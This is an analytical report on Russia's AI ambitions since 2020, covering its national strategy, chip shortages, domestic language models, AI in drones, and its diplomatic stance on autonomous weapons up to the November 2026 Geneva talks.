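Putin announced a new edition of the strategy at an AI conference and promised more research on generative AI and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. The government adopted it in February 2024, the year of the strategy's first marker. CSIS says the revised document names the United States and China as the leading powers, acknowledges Russia's limited access to computing resources and scientific cooperation, and concentrates on applying AI. Markotkin and Chernenko had reached a similar verdict in 2020.

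The targets changed too. The 2020 article cited plans to increase papers at top AI conferences from 30 in 2018 to 500 in 2030, and specialists trained each year from 650 to 6,000. The revised strategy aims for 450 conference papers, 450 journal papers, and 15,500 graduates a year. Its baseline of 3,048 graduates in 2022 may reflect a broader definition as well as real growth. It also aims to raise computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion operations per second) by 2030. These figures don't show what Russia has achieved since.

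Official claims remain ambitious. In November 2025 Putin projected that AI would contribute more than 11 trillion roubles to GDP by 2030. A year later he proposed updating the strategy again, to extend to 2036, and called for AI in all areas of the economy and people's lives, according to an unsigned Kommersant news item. *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略* (栾, 2026), a dispatch for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists his demands for domestic models, including more digitised training data and a setting on mobile devices that lets users choose a Russian model.

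Putin has also softened the remark that opens the 2020 article, that the leader in AI would become "the master of the world". He now says that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, according to RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026). BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Gref and Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, acknowledged more bluntly that Russia lagged behind China and the United States. Both companies want state support and so have reason to stress their difficulties, but the admission also reflects badly on their own products.

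### Chips and people

Russia makes no advanced chips. Its supercomputers for training AI date from before the full-scale war and run on older Nvidia processors, according to the Reuters report *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (AsiaOne, 2026). Gref went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to its most advanced chips, but a person with knowledge of the talks called them inconclusive.

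Sanctions took time to take full effect. For a while, Russian buyers obtained servers with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, through "parallel import", which bypasses the manufacturer. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites data from the company Kodik showing that such deliveries fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, while waiting times grew from two months to six. These are one company's figures, but they fit the Reuters account.

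In November 2025 Putin insisted that public administration, the security services and defence must use only domestic AI. But by October 2026 a government working group was proposing to allow foreign AI hardware in critical infrastructure and state systems because Russia had none of its own, CNews reported.

Putin has also presented nuclear power as a way to expand computing, according to NEI Magazine's 2025 article *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. More electricity would help, since he lists power and grid capacity among the bottlenecks, but it would not replace missing processors. Existing machines are also at risk. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian data centres and supercomputers in 2026, Putin signed a decree that lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree.

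The loss of people is harder to measure. The economist Aleksei Kiselev's *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) refers to the emigration of "huge numbers of specialists", and The Moscow Times' opinion article also describes a mass departure, but neither gives a figure. The effect on companies is clearer. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set up Nebius Group, which is based in the Netherlands and in 2025 signed a multibillion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. The war damaged both of the competitive advantages that Markotkin and Chernenko had named, Russia's skilled computer specialists and its large domestic IT companies.

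### Russian language models

Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI show that Russian companies can build and maintain chatbots. Sberbank presented a new version of GigaChat in November 2026. Kiselev describes such projects as niche products for the domestic market, particularly the state sector.

CSIS adds that Russian developers mostly adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, instead of building large models from scratch. The models they adapt include the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. This saves computing power and gives Russia useful applications at low cost, but it leaves developers dependent on what foreign companies choose to release.

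Russian businesses have also turned in large numbers to "grey" intermediaries for access to foreign AI, a market that hardly existed at the end of 2025, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026). They would have little reason to do this if domestic models met their needs. The willingness to adopt AI that Microsoft measured in 2020 seems to have lasted, and part of the benefit now goes to foreign developers.

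### AI in drones

The paper's prediction of success with military AI looks more accurate in light of the war. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found no equipment for communicating with an operator, but enough computing power to run AI software on board. The drones flew where jamming had cut off signals, chose targets independently and seemed to coordinate using visual markings. The technical evidence comes from Russia's opponent, and the lack of a radio link alone does not show how well a drone can tell a tank from a bus. CSIS reports that Russia has continued to develop the V2U despite civilian casualties.

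Russia's success in drones came mainly from outside the organisations the 2020 article had listed. Civilian engineers and volunteers built the Molniya drone in makeshift workshops, and the state paid for mass production after the drone had proved effective at the front. CSIS found that AI has advanced fastest in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. Markotkin and Chernenko mention the Orion drone among those tested in Syria. CSIS treats its maker, Kronshtadt, as a cautionary case of large claims about autonomy without deployment at scale. Orion's AI mainly helps a human operator analyse data from the drone's sensors.

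The parts are mostly foreign too. Of 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones and other uncrewed systems, more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, as did 57% of the processors. China supplied less than 9% of the components. A small drone can run on ordinary commercial electronics, which are hard to keep out of Russia, while training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. This helps explain how Russia could advance in battlefield autonomy while falling further behind in language models.

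### Carnegie's verdict in 2026

Kiselev's July 2026 article, also published by Carnegie, is harsher than the 2020 one. Markotkin and Chernenko attributed Russia's lag to a late start and a small venture capital market, among other things, and thought "smart investing" could bring results. Kiselev blames weak property rights, a lack of political competition and courts that are not independent. If he is right, more money would do little good, because entrepreneurs who cannot protect a successful company in Russia will build one elsewhere. He points out that research spending has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010, and that shares in VK, a state-backed internet company, have lost more than 80% of their value in five years.

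Kiselev's explanation fits the departure of Nebius but not China's success in AI. He argues that regimes in which a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation, yet he names China's DeepSeek beside ChatGPT as a product that is transforming the world economy. China has neither political competition nor independent courts, so its much larger market, capital and electronics industry must also matter. These are closer to the factors the 2020 article emphasised. Kiselev also does not discuss military AI, where the state is the customer and weak property rights may matter less.

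### What the authors could have known

Markotkin and Chernenko could not reasonably have predicted the full-scale invasion, the emigration that followed or attacks on data centres. ChatGPT was released more than two years after their article, which does not discuss language models. Without the war, their forecast of local leadership in some civilian fields might have been more likely to come true.

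The institutional problem was already familiar. Kiselev recalls that at a 2016 panel organised by Sberbank, the American historian of science Loren Graham told his hosts that Russia was good at inventing technology but bad at commercialising it. "You want the milk without the cow," he said. The 2020 article mentions the shortage of venture capital but does not discuss why investors stayed away.

The 2020 Carnegie analysis also overlooked Russia's dependence on foreign chips. It cited Sberbank's Christofari supercomputer, the 29th most powerful in the world at its launch in 2019, as a sign of significant progress, but did not address who made its processors or whether Russia could buy more. Western countries had imposed sanctions over Ukraine in 2014, so a further loss of access was a foreseeable risk.

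## Russian positions on autonomous weapons and military AI

In August 2018, shortly before the LAWS expert group met in Geneva, Chernenko reported in Kommersant that Russia would accept a political declaration on human control over autonomous weapons but would reject binding limits. *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), a study from the American research institute FPRI, cites the article under her name and dates it 16 August. TASS's *Kommersant: Russia opposes ban of fully autonomous combat systems* and The Moscow Times' *Russia Opposes Killer Robot Ban, Media Reports* (2018) summarize the article.

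The Foreign Ministry told Kommersant that full artificial intelligence did not yet exist, that ideas about autonomous weapons were "very superficial and speculative", and that civilian and military work on autonomy was hard to separate. Summaries of its comments on existing law contradict each other. TASS's English wording suggests that the ministry doubted whether current law was sufficient, while The Moscow Times reported that it thought the law already applied and did not need updating. The Moscow Times version is almost certainly right, because doubts about existing law would be a reason for a treaty, and Russia has argued ever since that the law is adequate.

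France and Germany had proposed the declaration, while 26 other countries wanted a ban. Russia's support was conditional. The ministry said its delegation would look at the "specific content" and at whether the text reflected Russia's position. Since the expert group decides by consensus, Russia could have blocked any wording it disliked, so its offer of support committed it to very little.

It is also unclear whether Russia kept to its offer to support a declaration. Klare (2018), in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'*, lists Russia with the United States, Israel and South Korea among the countries that rejected a declaration as well as a ban, but Kommersant's report on the outcome repeated that Russia had been ready to support the declaration. The Americans would have stopped it anyway. Joshua Dorosin, a State Department lawyer, told the meeting that Washington could not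 support negotiations on a treaty, a declaration or a code of conduct.

TASS's *Press review* (2018) summarises that second Kommersant report without naming its author, so there is no basis for crediting it to Chernenko. The newspaper quoted Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She regretted that countries developing their own autonomous weapons, including Russia, had held up the talks. The delegates agreed on ten possible principles, including respect for the laws of war, and states endorsed a list of eleven in 2019. But in November 2018 the parties to the CCW failed to move the talks to a higher level, mainly because Russia and a few others opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association.

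### The Carnegie article on diplomacy

Markotkin and Chernenko set out the official position again in their 2020 Carnegie Endowment article. Russia considered it premature to discuss limits because there were no agreed terms and no lethal autonomous weapons existed. It accepted the need for human control but wanted the forms of control to "remain at the discretion of states". In the official statement they quoted, Russia described the ultimate goal of the talks as exploring how to use such weapons "in a most adequate manner". Given that goal, Russia is unlikely to accept a ban, however well experts define the weapons.

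The authors thought the official reasons only partly explained Russia's opposition to a ban. They wrote that Russia saw itself as a leader in AI and robotics and was promoting the interests of its defence industry. This is frank for a journalist who depends on access to the Foreign Ministry. They described no lobbying, but noted that the United States, Israel and Britain had successful weapons projects and held similar views. China was a partial exception, since in 2018 it supported a ban on using these weapons but not on developing them. The pattern fits the authors' explanation, although a government with such projects also has military reasons to protect them.

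Markotkin and Chernenko found Russia more cooperative on AI ethics. In March 2020 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, convened an expert group to draft recommendations on it. The group's Russian member, Maxim Fedorov of the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, called for a move "from polarity to international cooperation". Markotkin and Chernenko concluded that Russia seemed to support universal norms for AI. UNESCO's members adopted a voluntary recommendation in November 2021. But the conclusion was too broad, because Russia now opposes bringing ethics into talks on military AI.

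### Bans and the consensus rule

Markotkin and Chernenko also mistakenly wrote in the article that similar formats had led to bans on cluster bombs, napalm, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, which makes the Geneva talks look more promising than they were. Only the 1995 ban on blinding lasers clearly fits. The CCW restricts the use of mines and the use of napalm near civilians, but bans neither weapon. Supporters of a complete ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated the 1997 Ottawa Convention outside the CCW. Another group of states negotiated the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions outside it too, after a CCW conference had failed to agree on negotiations.

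States negotiated the mine and cluster munitions treaties outside the CCW because any party to the CCW can block a decision. Business Standard (2018) reported Wareham's complaint that "a small minority of states or even a single one" could hold back the majority. Chernenko and her colleagues wanted to take a ban on autonomous cyber weapons to the LAWS expert group that year, and the same rule would have applied there. States that negotiate separately can write stricter rules, but they cannot bind those that stay away. Russia, the United States and China have joined neither treaty.

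The ban on blinding lasers shows that consensus can work, but states agreed to it before armies depended on the weapon. That timing counts against the Foreign Ministry's argument that it is too early to regulate weapons that do not exist.

### Russia's case in its own papers

Russia gave its arguments most fully in two papers for the UN: *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*, submitted to the Secretary-General in 2025, and a June 2026 working paper responding to the Secretary-General's report on military AI.

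Russia argues in both documents that states must first agree on terms. The 2025 submission adds that a definition of AI weapons must allow for future technology, must not rely solely on what the weapons do, and must not be open to a reading that limits technical progress. These conditions make agreement harder, because the usual definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) relies on what they do, and a definition that can never limit progress could hardly support a ban.

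FPRI found that Russia's Defence Ministry uses a broad working definition at home, covering uncrewed equipment that operates by remote control as well as autonomously. But in Geneva, Russian delegates wanted to discuss only "fully autonomous" systems. The ministry's definition excludes munitions, which could leave out loitering munitions such as the Lancet, a drone that destroys itself when it hits its target.

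Russia's central claim is that existing law is enough. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Nearly all states accept that these rules apply to AI weapons, but supporters of a treaty doubt that the rules are enough. Some opponents of the weapons believe that no machine will ever tell a fighter from a civilian reliably enough to comply. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed their call for specific prohibitions and restrictions. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to the United Nations' *UN Geneva press briefing chaired by Alessandra Vellucci, Director,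 UN Information Service* (2026).

Russia points out that Article 36 does not prescribe how states should conduct a review or require them to share the results, and considers this flexibility an advantage. The flexibility is also a serious weakness, because other governments cannot tell whether a review was thorough or even took place.

Russia accepts human control in principle but wants each state to choose the form. The methods it lists include limits on the types of target and on the area and length of an operation, as well as testing, training and quality control in production. Limits on targets and area could protect civilians, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to make similar limits binding. But quality control in production doesn't give anyone control over whom a drone attacks, and the Russian proposal would let a state choose the weakest methods and no others.

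The Russian Federation also wrote in 2025 that a human operator "or a higher-level control system" must be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon. This wording would allow one machine to supervise another. Even so, the Russian V2U drone, which apparently has no link to an operator, would seem not to meet the requirement. Russia places responsibility for using a weapon on the official who assigns its task and orders its use. That official could then be prosecuted, but may have been unable to foresee which vehicle the drone would select.

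Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which some states promote, as having nothing to do with law. In a 2026 paper, it also dismissed "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective. Yet the same paper lists reliability as an advantage of military AI, and greater reliability as a method of human control.

Russia also argues that AI can spare civilians by aiming more accurately and making fewer mistakes. In 2025 it listed the operator's moral and religious attitudes among the sources of error that AI could remove. But a soldier's refusal to fire at people who may be civilians is also a moral attitude, and removing it would not make war safer for those people.

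Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) uses the war in Ukraine to test Russia's claim that existing law and human control are enough. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120% rise in total casualties from 2024. Mako takes this as evidence that AI-assisted weapons have made compliance with the law worse. But people pilot many of these drones, including those on fibre-optic cables, which keep the operator in control throughout, so the figures are weak evidence about autonomy. They are more damaging to Russia's claim, because existing law and human control were both in place when Russian forces carried out the deliberate attacks on civilians described in UN reports that Mako cites.

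Russia's objection to "responsible" military AI, the subject of a series of international summits called REAIM, is harder to dismiss. Russia asks who would decide whether a state was using AI responsibly, and suspects that the leading countries would write standards to suit themselves. But its own proposal would let each government judge itself, which is a similar problem.

Russia wants the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to remain the main forum. It opposes a new open-ended working group on military AI, partly because the UN is short of money. In cyber diplomacy, it campaigned for such a group and for a treaty, arguing that existing law was not enough. It opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons and considers existing law sufficient there. National interest explains this difference better than legal theory does, since a weapons treaty could restrict drones that Russia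 is using at the front. The United States has resisted binding rules in both fields.

### The 2018 reasons after Ukraine

The claim that autonomous weapons do not exist was already doubtful before the full-scale war. FPRI notes that in 2021 Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu announced that Russia had begun producing robots able to fight autonomously, while Russian diplomats still described LAWS as a future technology. The V2U's probable use in combat has weakened the claim further. The Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi also described tests near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in which drones operated without human control, according to Komersant.ua's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*. A developer has reason to advertise such results, but there is now evidence from both sides. The Foreign Ministry could still say that full artificial intelligence does not exist,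 but a drone does not need it to pick out and attack a vehicle.

Russia has changed its argument accordingly. In 2018 it argued that rules were premature because the weapons did not exist. In 2025 it wrote that existing highly automated systems should not be treated as a "special" category in need of immediate limits, because their automation makes them effective and precise.

Civilian technology is still hard to separate from military technology, and this has probably become harder, since Russian drones use many ordinary commercial components. This difficulty is a good argument against restricting the technology, but a weak one against rules on how armies use it. Russia itself wrote in 2026 that talks should focus on military uses of AI rather than on the technology.

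The lack of agreed terms is now a weaker excuse. According to an unsigned Kommersant item, the LAWS expert group met from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted a report with agreed basic concepts on the definition and use of autonomous weapons. The report is not legally binding, but the group works by consensus, so it could not have adopted the report without Russia's agreement.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

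The same Kommersant item, from 19 October, reports that Oleg Postnikov, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, told Interfax that Russia did not support the efforts of "radically minded states" to achieve an immediate ban. He said Washington also rejected bans and restrictions.

This was an unfair description of what most of the other side wanted. Around 100 countries supported binding rules for weapons with varying degrees of autonomy, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026). The seven states leading the campaign, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed a year of treaty negotiations.

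The CCW's review conference ended shortly before 5am on 21 November without agreement on binding rules, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. The parties accepted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. They have two years to develop it. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted such rules told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

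Russia got much of what it had asked for in June, including a consensus process within the CCW, but it also compromised. It helped stop the talks from advancing in 2018, and as recently as June it called discussion of restrictions premature. It has now agreed to help write an instrument by a deadline. Russia can still block the text or insist that it remain voluntary. If it does, the countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines, probably without Russia.

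### The Russian resolution on AI

Later that month, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, adopted a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The vote was 79 to 57 with 42 abstentions, according to an unsigned Kommersant item of 25 November, and the full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations, and that Western states had tried to delay important decisions.

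The draft leaves out military uses. It calls for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Five months earlier, in a June paper, Russia had called that principle counterproductive in talks on military AI. Russia also objected in the paper to basing those talks on UN resolutions that some countries had voted against. Its own resolution would not meet that standard, since fewer than half of the 178 countries that took part in the vote supported it.
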